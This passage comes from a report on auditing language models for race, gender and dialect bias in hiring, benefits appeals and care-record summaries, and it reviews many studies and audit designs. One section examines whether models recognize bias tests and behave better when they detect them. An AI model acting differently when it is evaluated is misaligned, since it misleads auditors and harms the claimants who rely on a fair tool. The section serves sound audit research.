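| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | Black +3.01 | 15.2% | Women +0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | Not significant | 11.7% | Women +0.68 |
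| Qwen3.5-397B, February 2026 | Black +1.04 | 5.6% | Women +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | Not significant | 7.4% | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | Black +1.60 | 5.9% | Women +0.67 |

GPT-3.5 approved 91 percent of applicants, so its 2.12-point gap means it rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than White ones.

A model with no significant gap can still be very unstable. GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13 percent of applicants in the race test. Among pairs where it accepted at least one applicant, it rejected the other about six times in ten, even though their records were identical. Those reversals favored White names 1,382 times and Black names 1,421 times, so they almost canceled out. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero but reported no reruns under the same name, so some of the reversals may be noise.

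Gao and colleagues suspect that the change in direction came from post-training, in which a developer shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. On their account, early models reproduced the preference for White applicants in that text, later training pushed models past equality, and the newest models are moving back toward it. The Wharton summary also suggests overcorrection. This explanation is plausible, but neither study compared a model before and after post-training, and one old model is weak evidence about a whole generation. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favored women and non-White people.

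Other work on newer models supports the claim that the effects have become small. *Minimal But Conditional* tried to provoke bias in three models by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding "culture fit" language that real employers use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout. The models seemed to prefer more experienced candidates, but mostly because of how the researchers had built the résumés. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* also found less gender and racial bias in recent models, although bias over educational background remained.

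### Rating one person, choosing between two, or estimating pay

The question a model is asked can affect the result as much as the model's age. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and all 22 favored women significantly. When the same models scored one CV at a time from 1 to 10, the difference was a negligible 0.09 standard deviations, and no model showed a significant gap.

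A forced choice can magnify a slight preference. Suppose a model would score two CVs 8.02 and 8.01. Rounded to whole numbers, both get an 8, but if the model has to choose, the first candidate wins outright. More generally, suppose the perceived difference in quality between two CVs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a woman's name adds a bonus δ. The woman then wins with probability

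$$P(\text{woman chosen}) = \Phi(\delta / \sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bonus of 0.17σ, about a sixth of the typical difference between two CVs, produces the 56.9 percent. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, which makes σ small and gives the name more influence than it would have in a pool of very unequal candidates.

Being listed first influenced the models' choices about twice as much as having a woman's name. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, equivalent to a bonus of 0.35σ. An auditor who always listed the man first could have reported that the models chose men about 57 percent of the time, even though the same models prefer women. Rozado avoided this error by reversing the names. Even neutral labels had an effect, since the models chose "Candidate A" over "Candidate B" 52.3 percent of the time.

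*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, extended the design to 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. In 12 of these kinds of decision, the chosen person gained something, such as asylum, a mortgage or urgent medical treatment. The models chose women for these 56.4 percent of the time when the file stated gender and 54.1 percent when it gave only a name. In the other 12, the chosen person lost something, such as through a layoff, eviction or deportation, and the models chose women 48.7 percent of the time. Race had almost no effect, and Rozado detected none when names were the only signal.

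In an audit of evictions alone, the models would have looked close to neutral between men and women. An auditor should therefore word the question the way the deployed tool does, since asking which tenant should get a flat and asking which should be evicted can give different results.

Comparing candidates directly can also reveal a disadvantage for Black candidates. *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, a student-led poster by Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues at Texas A&M University, tested four models on identical résumés. When the models ranked the résumés together, Black candidates placed 0.28 positions lower on average. When the models scored each résumé separately on a 100-point scale, no difference reached one point. The direction also varied by model, and a GPT model favored Black men over White women.

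These comparisons are the relevant evidence for an employer who ranks applicants. Nevada's tool drafts a ruling on one appeal at a time, so tests on single files match its use more closely. Those tests also usually find the smallest gaps.

Models have favored women when choosing between candidates but men when estimating pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The men's versions received estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher. A model may answer a salary question by predicting the labor market, where men earn more on average, and a hiring question by judging merit. Neither Keita nor Rozado tested that explanation. Whether or not it is correct, an employer who used the estimates to set offers would underpay women.

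The versions in Keita and colleagues' test differed in honorifics, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic", as well as names. On 300 résumés with identical descriptions, the man's name, honorific and pronouns together raised the estimate from three of four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four in the role of a senior expert. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and a Llama model favored women when choosing among candidates but assigned them lower salaries.

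A more realistic prompt can also change the result. In an experiment by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, adding realistic hiring context produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female applicants. An audit that uses a short, clean prompt may therefore miss a gap that appears with the employer's actual instructions.

### Whether the rating and ranking reversal generalizes

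Lukk argued that differences in format explain much of the disagreement between studies. The benchmark contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, and divided $10,000 among the people asking.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Black claimants placed as high as White claimants, while Asian claimants came 0.067 positions lower and Hispanic claimants 0.044 lower, although the interval for Hispanic claimants just included zero. The effects are small, but for Asian claimants the direction reversed between ratings and rankings.

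In the transparent version of the money task, the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names, and the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories among the groups to measure the average effect of race. Equal splits fell to 2 percent in the race comparisons. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

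Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of who gained, so random differences raise the average instead of canceling out. Varied stories create many such differences, which equal splits avoid. The benchmark doesn't include a placebo test, which would use the same variety of stories but compare arbitrary groups of names from a single race and sex. Such a test would have shown how large a gap to expect by chance.

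Vohra and Ravikiran did include a placebo when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four.

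Before collecting data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring reverses between rating and ranking. The gap did not reverse, and the estimated difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

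They set equivalence margins at the effect sizes Lukk had reported, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, to find out how large an effect they could rule out.

In the hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half of Lukk's effect, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The equivalence test put an upper bound of 0.084 points on the advantage, just inside the margin. This rules out an effect as large as Lukk's, but not one three-quarters as large. The advantage was similar in lending, at 0.045 points, and there was almost none in triage. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the figures are compatible with a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings.

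The first set of hiring rankings was inconclusive because its interval was wide, from −0.15 to 0.20 positions. After seeing this result, the researchers collected four times as many new rankings and disclosed that they had done so. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions in favor of Black applicants. The equivalence test bounded any penalty at 0.052 positions, within the 0.067 margin.

However, the equivalence test compared Black and White applicants, while the margin came from the ranking penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants, because Lukk found none for Black claimants. The test therefore does not rule out a penalty for Asian applicants.

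Vohra and Ravikiran did not extend the rankings in lending and triage. The smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times Lukk's effect. A penalty as large as the one in the charity study could exist in either field without showing up in their results.

The yes-or-no results look much more precise, but they come from only 12 profiles per field. In hiring, the gap was 0.2 points against Black applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favor. If most of the profiles were clear-cut, a name had little chance of changing the decision.

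Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original requests on their five models. The results pointed in the same directions as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. The studies' results might differ because of the charity requests, because of chance, or because Vohra and Ravikiran let models give applicants equal ranks. Their design can't separate these causes.

As in Rozado's experiments, the order in which applicants were listed affected their rankings. The first-listed applicant gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more than race or sex. An auditor can remove the order effect from a comparison of groups by rotating the order, and an employer who uses such rankings should do the same.

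### Small effects or recognizable tests

The small effects in recent studies may mean that names barely affect recent models' outputs, or that names affect them in ordinary use but have little effect when a prompt looks like a bias test. In the second case, an agency could pass its audit and still discriminate.

Models recognize the most obvious tests. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. When the request contained four copies of one application under names associated with different races, every model always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list. When asked to answer in their own words, the models described 89 percent of these requests as bias tests.

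In those transparent tests, the models also gave all four applicants the same rank every time. They did the same when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and they labeled 89 percent of those requests bias tests too. The equal ranks do not show that the models were hiding a preference, because an equal rank is the correct answer for identical applications. A transparent ranking test therefore cannot show how a model treats people whose applications differ, whether or not the model identified it as a test.

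The multiple-choice question also exaggerated how often models recognized a bias test. Models chose the "fairness test" option for 70 percent of the disguised rankings, but also for 74 percent of the placebo rankings, which contained no comparison between groups. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2 percent of the disguised rankings as bias tests, and none of the applications presented one at a time.

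Models may show less bias when they recognize that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. In a task about betting and donations, the sentence greatly reduced the measured bias and made models more likely to mention that they were being tested. However, this wasn't a name-swap test, and the sentence could have reduced the bias simply by prompting the models to be careful.

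A model might also behave differently in a bias test without detecting that it is being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that test-like prompts change measured gender bias, and proposed that these prompts resemble bias tests in the model's training data. Lukk considers both explanations for the equal splits, and also that an equal split may be the right answer when two requests differ only in the name. But Lukk objects that a model with that principle should also apply it when the comparison is less obvious.

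If models hide a substantial bias when they recognize a test, the bias should appear when they don't recognize it. The best evidence comes from Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings and single applications, where the gaps were close to zero. However, a model could recognize a test without saying so, and the questions about recognition measure only what it reports. Lukk's disguised money tasks showed larger gaps, but without a placebo it is unclear how much of the increase came from the names.

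Small effects are the better-supported explanation for hiring decisions where names are the only signal, but "nearly unbiased" is slightly too strong. Gao and colleagues' larger test found gaps of 1.04 and 1.60 points in two models from 2026. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, was also among the five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested.

A better experiment would change how recognizable the test is while keeping the files the same. An auditor could run borderline files one at a time in three versions: as deployed, with a sentence saying the run tests for demographic bias, and with a sentence of similar length about a routine accuracy check. If names barely affect the model's decisions, the gap between names will be small in all three. If the model suppresses a bias when it detects a bias test, the gap should be larger in the deployed version than in the version that announces the test. The accuracy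 version would show whether any mention of checking has the same effect.

That design fails if the model already recognizes the deployed version as a test, because the gap would then be small everywhere. Copies of live cases, run through the agency's own software with only the names changed, would be harder for the model to tell apart from ordinary work. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers could also try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether a gap appears. Lukk suggests using a model with a public training process, so that researchers can check whether examples of bias tests in the training data cause the good behavior.

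### How little of the evidence concerns benefits

Most of these studies test hiring. Tamkin and colleagues included welfare benefits and public housing, but each was one item in a list of 70, with a short description written by a language model. Rozado's asylum and eviction scenarios required a choice between two people, which a benefits office normally doesn't make. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) covers government benefits and found that race, gender and age affected the answers, but the signal was the user's writing style, not a name.

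Lukk's charity requests come closest to the reasoning in a benefits case, because the models had to weigh how much a person needed help and whether they were to blame. Blame had a far larger effect than race. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people who had made a voluntary choice, such as quitting to look for better work. People who had made a voluntary choice received $691 more than those whose need came from something stigmatized, such as drinking. Mentioning treatment or another attempt to recover added $795. The largest average gap by race, in the disguised tests, was $121.

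An unemployment appeals tool is supposed to consider fault, so a strong reaction to blame is partly correct, but it would be an error in a program that bases payments on income alone. An auditor of the housekeeper's appeal needs to know whether the model assigns her more blame than it would assign a man for the same resignation. Lukk analyzed race and blame separately, so the published averages don't show this.

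None of these studies gave a model a hearing transcript, the relevant law and a set of earlier appeals, and then compared the rulings it drafted under different names. A state that buys an appeals tool can't take a null result from résumé screening as evidence about its own system, so it will have to run that test on its own files.

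## Test identity cues other than names

A name-swap test keeps the testimony the same in both versions of a file, so it can't detect a penalty for the housekeeper's dialect or her use of an interpreter. It also can't detect one for her address, her school, a gap in her work history or a disability.

Models can favor a group when tested with names and disfavor it when tested with another cue. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the people in short texts. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3 percentage points on average. When Törnberg rewrote self-introductions from standard American English into African American English, all 19 rated the speaker as less hireable, by 31 points on average. An auditor who tested only names would have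 concluded that these models favor Black applicants.

### Dialect

African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, which many but not all Black Americans speak. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) began the modern work on how language models treat it. The study adapted the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. Models read tweets in African American English or Standard American English and described the writer, with no mention of race. They attributed more negative traits to people who wrote in African American English and, in a sentencing task, punished them more severely. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that this dialect bias contrasted especially sharply with how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described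 Black people when the prompt named race, which was positively.

Later models still show the pattern in judgments of character. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets on 12 traits, using 2,019 pairs in which both tweets had the same intent. When the models rated each tweet alone, most gaps between dialects were small to moderate, and the largest were for traits such as articulateness (about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations). When the models saw both tweets together, the gaps usually grew, by 52 percent on average in DeepSeek-V3. Stating the dialect in the prompt often widened the side-by-side gaps further. This result and Hofmann's could both hold, because Hofmann's explicit prompts named a race and these named a dialect, although Kondapally and colleagues present the two results as contrary.

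Törnberg tested newer models, including GPT-5. The largest gap, 77 points, was for whether a text sounded professional. That question is partly about register, so some of the gap may only mean that the models noticed informal speech. The hireability result is more worrying, but it is based on 15 pairs of short introductions, and the models had little else to judge. Törnberg also didn't test a version in informal standard English, which would have separated a reaction to the dialect from a reaction to informality.

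The effects look much smaller when the model has facts to use. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-5.2, answer questions about health care, salaries and legal rights. They signaled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Dialect had its largest effects in OLMo 2 7B, where it changed outcomes by 4 to 8 percent, raising them in two kinds of question and lowering them in the third.

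That model never identified the dialect's users as Black, and GPT-5.2 did so for only 9.7 percent of the dialect prompts. The prompt's reading level helped predict every model's answers on every task. Asking a model for the claimant's race is a useful way to check whether a name signals race, but it can't validate a dialect test, because dialect can change the output even when the model doesn't guess the claimant's race.

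Tonneau and colleagues also counted how often one type of cue disagreed with the majority of cues about which group did better. This happened in 32.4 percent of comparisons for race and 22.6 percent for gender. These disagreements are a good reason to report results for each cue separately instead of averaging them, though the percentages aren't error rates, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

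A drafting model may also change a person's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English, even after a passage in African American English. A model summarizing the housekeeper's testimony might therefore "correct" her grammar and change her meaning.

### Second-language speech and hesitant answers

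*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) uses job interview transcripts, the closest material to hearing transcripts. The researchers recorded interviews with 100 people in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, transcribed them by speech recognition, removed names and places, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them. Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower hireability scores. The gap was still 0.44 points on a five-point scale after the researchers adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary and similar features. Varying the names on 50 of the Indian transcripts to signal gender, caste and region had no robust effect.

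This result doesn't prove that the models penalized Indian English. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group was 30 or older, and work experience gives people better examples to use in interviews. Speech recognition may also have mistranscribed Indian accents more often. That problem applies to any agency that transcribes hearings automatically, because the drafting model receives only the transcript, including its errors.

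Better-controlled comparisons found similar effects. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that six models, like Japanese readers, rated second-language writing lower than native writing, especially on fluency. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that, for ten interview questions, models preferred confident answers over hedged ones of equivalent quality. In an appeal, a similar preference could make a cautious claimant look less credible than a manager who is used to giving statements.

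### Real conversations before benefit questions

The most direct evidence on benefits comes from Kearney, Binns and Gal, in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used 8,011 real chatbot conversations rather than text rewritten to imitate a group. The conversations came from 1,396 people who had also reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. After each conversation, the researchers asked the same set of questions, each as if it were the user's next message, and compared the answers across groups.

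One hundred of the questions were about eligibility for US government benefits. They covered 50 benefits, with one question for each where the user qualified and one where the user didn't. Each question included all the facts needed to decide. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible than to tell men, although gender was irrelevant to eligibility.

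The study's sensitivity score is the percentage of questions on which a group's answers differed significantly from the reference group's, in either direction. Its bias coefficient comes from a single statistical model of all the questions in a field and measures whether the answers consistently favored one group, which is directional bias in the terms used for name swaps. If answers shifted toward women on 25 of the 100 benefit questions and equally far toward men on another 25, the sensitivity score would be 50 percent and the bias coefficient about zero.

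Answers were sensitive to identity cues on more than half the questions for some groups and fields, but with thousands of conversations even a tiny change in probability can be statistically significant. The benefit coefficients appear only in charts and, judging by the axes, were no larger than about 0.05 in log odds. An effect of that size would lower a 50 percent chance of hearing "eligible" to about 48.8 percent. This would matter across a state's caseload but would rarely change one person's answer.

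The tests behind the sensitivity scores used a threshold of p < 0.05 for each question, with no reported correction for multiple comparisons. About 5 of 100 questions would therefore look sensitive by chance, which can't explain a score of 50 percent but could explain a good part of the 10 to 20 percent found for non-binary users. The questions also aren't independent because the same conversations precede all of them, so one unusual feature of the women's conversations could shift dozens of answers together.

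The groups were observational, so women and men may have raised different topics, and some users may have stated their gender. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so results for ethnicity may partly reflect region. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects and then changed abruptly to an identically worded benefit question, whereas a real claimant would describe her own case in her own words.

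Tonneau and colleagues reused the health, salary and legal questions with conversations from the same collection and from a second one, in which people had often started from the same prompt. They found almost no average difference between the answers given to Black and White users, and the models guessed from the conversation that a user was Black less than 2 percent of the time. They also cite newer work in which the topic of earlier conversation helped predict the advice. They didn't repeat the benefit questions, so the gender finding on those questions still comes from only two older models. That finding is a reason to run the test on a current tool, but not an estimate of how that tool will behave.

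### Build a cue test for a case file

An experiment on real files avoids most of these problems, because the auditor changes the claimant's wording and keeps her case.

1. List the cues that occur in a sample of the agency's files, and test the common ones at the strength at which they occur. A page of dense dialect tells the auditor little about a caseload where most statements contain one or two features.

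2. Rewrite the claimant's statement in another register. The housekeeper's "I asked my manager twice to put me back on days, and she said no both times" could become "I ask my manager two times to put me back on day shift, both times she say no." Change proficiency and confidence in separate versions, as *Style over Substance?* (2026) does with research papers.

3. Write a neutral version as a control, with about as many changes but in the original register: "Two times I asked my manager for my day shifts back, and each time she refused."

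4. Give the versions to bilingual reviewers, meaning people fluent in both languages or both dialects. Each reviewer should see one version of a statement and list its facts, including dates, amounts and how certain the speaker is. Repair or discard any set where the lists differ.

5. Run all the versions through the deployed tool, with repeats to measure the noise floor, and compare each rewrite with the neutral one.

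The reviewers are needed because small changes in grammar can change the evidence. In African American English, "she be putting me on nights" means that the manager regularly puts the speaker on nights, but a model or a careless rewriter might turn it into something that happened once. Hedges are even harder to vary without changing the evidence. "I think I asked her twice" is weaker testimony than "I asked her twice", so a referee could properly give it less weight. Hedges that only soften the tone, such as "I guess I was pretty upset", are safer to test.

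The neutral rewrite shows how much rewording alone changes the result. If the tool approves 50 percent of the original files, 48 percent with the neutral rewrite and 43 percent with the second-language rewrite, the second-language wording accounts for 5 of the 7 percentage points lost. For dialect, adding a version in informal standard English would supply the comparison missing from Törnberg's experiment.

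Other cues need different edits, but the logic is the same.

| Cue | Change to test | Control | When the cue is also evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Add a note that the claimant used one, with identical English testimony | A note that the hearing was by telephone | The parties dispute a translation |
| Address | Substitute a neighborhood with a different ethnic makeup | Another address in the original neighborhood | Residency or travel to work is at issue |
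| School | Substitute a school associated with another group | A similar school without that association | The job requires a particular qualification |
| Career gap | Give childcare as the reason | Give another reason for a gap of the same length | Recent earnings or experience count |
| Disability | Mention a condition unrelated to the claim | Mention an equally irrelevant personal detail | The condition affects eligibility or the work offered |

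There is little direct evidence on these cues in benefits files. The closest evidence is from emergency medicine. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which models harmfully reprioritized patients based on psychiatric history and homelessness, but not on race, language or insurance.

### What remains after redaction

Removing names and stated attributes is easy and stops a model from reacting to the name itself, but other details in the file can still reveal a person's ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. The models they checked identified ethnicity and gender with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did better than those with Malay or Indian markers. The best- and worst-placed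 groups differed by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, whether measured by how often they beat an unmarked résumé or by how often they received the top score for a job.

Deleting the languages line from a résumé may not hide the applicant's ethnicity, even though languages gave it away most easily. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave 620 Australian résumés the same language line and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 76 percent of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their success ranged from 9 to 69 percent.

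A model can infer a person's background without using it in a decision. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés, any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models shortlisted everybody, however, so the yes-or-no decisions were of little use for detecting an effect. Abdullah X found that the strength of a model's association between a Chilean surname and high status didn't reliably predict its decisions, which included legal-aid intake. The disparities Tan found may have depended on the language line, which Chen and Xiao held constant. When Tan varied only the stated language, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested. An auditor therefore has to measure the decisions that models make on redacted files.

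An agency should redact the file before the model drafts anything, because redacting a finished summary leaves in place any effect the name had on its wording. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from identical profiles under men's and women's names, then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple classifier still recovered the gender of the name with 82.5 percent accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models had used the neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) more often under women's names. The résumés barely revealed ethnicity. German offers more gendered alternatives than English, so the size of the effect may not carry over to English.

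Redaction can't remove a writing style without rewriting the testimony. An agency could have a model put every statement into standard English first, but that model might lose facts, and lose more for some claimants than for others. Retraining isn't dependable either. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, but the gaps in ratings shrank for some traits and grew for others.

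### Cues that must stay in the file

Some identity cues are also facts that can affect the decision. If a housekeeper quit to care for her mother, a tool that deletes family details because they hint at sex would delete her reason for quitting. A disability may explain why a job was unsuitable, and whether someone resigned may depend on the exact words of a disputed conversation. A fact has to stay if changing it could lead a caseworker who applies the rule correctly to a different result, though it can often be put in a less revealing form, such as "parent" for "mother".

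The same problem arises in hiring. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club may signal technical interest as well as gender, so an employer could have a legitimate reason to value it. Deleting context can also hurt the people the deletion is meant to protect. In a French experiment that Leininger and colleagues cite, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) found that participating firms became less likely to interview minority candidates when résumés were anonymous. One of their explanations was that recruiters could no longer make allowances for weak points in a minority candidate's record.

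When a relevant cue stays in the file, the auditor can check whether it carries the same weight for everyone by varying both the cue and the name. For example, a mother's stroke should help a daughter's claim as much as a son's. An agency considering redaction can run the same files with and without redaction, then compare the gaps between groups and the share of correct results in files where a fixed rule determines the answer. If that share falls, the redaction has probably removed evidence.

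## Compare the wording of summaries and assessments

Two drafts can recommend the same result and still give a caseworker different impressions of the claimant. Suppose a tool summarizes the housekeeper's appeal under a man's name as "He could not work nights because his mother had a stroke and cannot be alone" and under a woman's name as "She had family commitments that affected her availability." The second summary makes a much weaker case for good cause, although neither is false or states a decision.

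A name-swap test that compares only recommendations will not detect disparate treatment in the wording of summaries and assessments. The auditor therefore also has to compare the text, even though most differences in wording are harmless.

### How wording can disadvantage someone

The draft for the woman omits the stroke. A draft can also mention a fact but soften it, for example by turning "cannot be alone" into "needs some support". It can cast doubt on testimony by writing "she claims she asked for day shifts" where the other draft has "he asked for day shifts". It can also make the claimant look passive. "There was some discussion of day shifts" leaves out that she asked for them, which matters if the referee wants to know whether she tried to keep her job.

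The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a study by Kaplan and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 used more words about assertiveness, independence and achievement in recommendation letters for men, and more communal language for women. Calling female patients "demanding" or "overly sensitive" may also distort how staff manage their symptoms, according to *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care*.

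Whether a description hurts someone depends on the decision. "Copes well despite her illness" helps a job applicant, but it could reduce the home care an older woman receives. The auditor therefore has to decide, before reading any drafts, which wording would count against a person in that program.

### What each measure can detect

No single measure covers all of these differences.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
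|---|---|---|
| Word and theme counts | Terms or topics that appear more often for one group | Context, and rare phrases that matter a great deal in one case |
| Sentiment score | A more positive or negative tone | Whether that tone helps or harms the person |
| Text similarity | Any change in wording | Which draft is worse, and whether the change matters |
| Automated fact checking | Statements that the file doesn't support | Omissions and emphasis |
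| Trained coders | Omission, doubt, severity and blame, read in context | Small average differences, unless they code very many drafts |
| Model judge | Wording that changes a score or decision | Effects on human readers, and assumptions it shares with the drafting model |

The two sentences about the housekeeper show why it is risky to rely on only one of these measures. A sentiment tool might rate the woman's sentence as more positive because it doesn't mention a stroke. A fact checker would pass both. A similarity score would be low, but so would the score for two equally good paraphrases. Bouchard and colleagues describe similarity as a stricter standard than equal sentiment. It is probably too strict for prose, since even an unbiased model would not produce identical text.

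### Care records from a London council

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, compared summaries of real case records, which few other studies have done. The records came from a London council's adult social care department and dated from 2010 to 2020. In each one, a social worker briefly described an older person's needs.

Rickman began with records on 3,046 people, kept portraits of 200 to 500 words, and removed duplicates. Rickman also removed portraits that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the person's gender would not leave a comparable situation. This excluded some of the cases where a person's sex matters most.

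Llama 3, a model from Meta, corrected the spelling and then rewrote each portrait for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "woman" became "man". Software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, ignoring gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. Rickman discarded the pairs that failed, which left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

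Four models summarized both versions: BART and T5, from 2019, and small versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion), from 2024. Each model ran with six length settings, from 50 tokens to no limit, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

Rickman then counted terms related to four themes. Both versions of a portrait used each term equally often, so any difference in the totals had to come from the summaries.

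| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used more terms about physical health, mental health and appearance for men than for women, and all three differences were statistically significant after correction. For physical health, the difference was about one extra term in every five or six summaries. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any theme. For the two health themes, its totals for men and women were within 1 percent of each other, so this looks like real similarity rather than the result of a weak test.

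Counts of individual words show more clearly how Gemma's summaries of women and men differed. Gemma used "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him. Under a tight length limit, describing the document may also leave less room for the woman's needs. "Disabled" appeared once for women and 18 times for men, "unable" 276 and 373 times, and "complex" 105 and 167 times. "Despite" was more common for women, often in sentences about how well they managed.

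In one pair, Gemma's summary of the man's case included his hospital admission after a fall and his treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's replaced the three diagnoses with "subsequent health complications". In another, Gemma described the man as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as "independent" despite her limitations.

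Rickman selected these examples, so they don't show how often such large differences occur. The word counts also don't always agree with the examples. Gemma used "able" more often for men (848 times, against 689 for women), although several of the examples describe women as able to cope. An auditor who counts words should also read a random sample of the sentences containing those words.

The missing diagnoses were mostly true information that Gemma left out about the women, not illnesses it made up for the men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across the four models, where a term had no basis in the original record. Eleven of those concerned women and seven concerned men.

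### Check the measuring tools first

Rickman planned to use three sentiment tools and first tested each on the original portraits, before any model had summarized them. The male and female versions described the same needs, so an unbiased tool should have scored them alike. According to the appendix to the working paper, *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), two of the tools, SiEBERT and Regard, showed no significant difference. The third, based on DistilBERT, showed a large one, with effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.39, compared with less than 0.02 for the others. Rickman dropped this tool, which would have indicated gender bias even in a summarizer that copied its input word for word.

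A tool that passes this check may still not measure what the auditor cares about. The two remaining tools' scores on the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09. Regard scored longer summaries more positively, while SiEBERT scored them more negatively. For BART, SiEBERT scored the women's summaries as more positive, while Regard scored the men's as slightly more positive.

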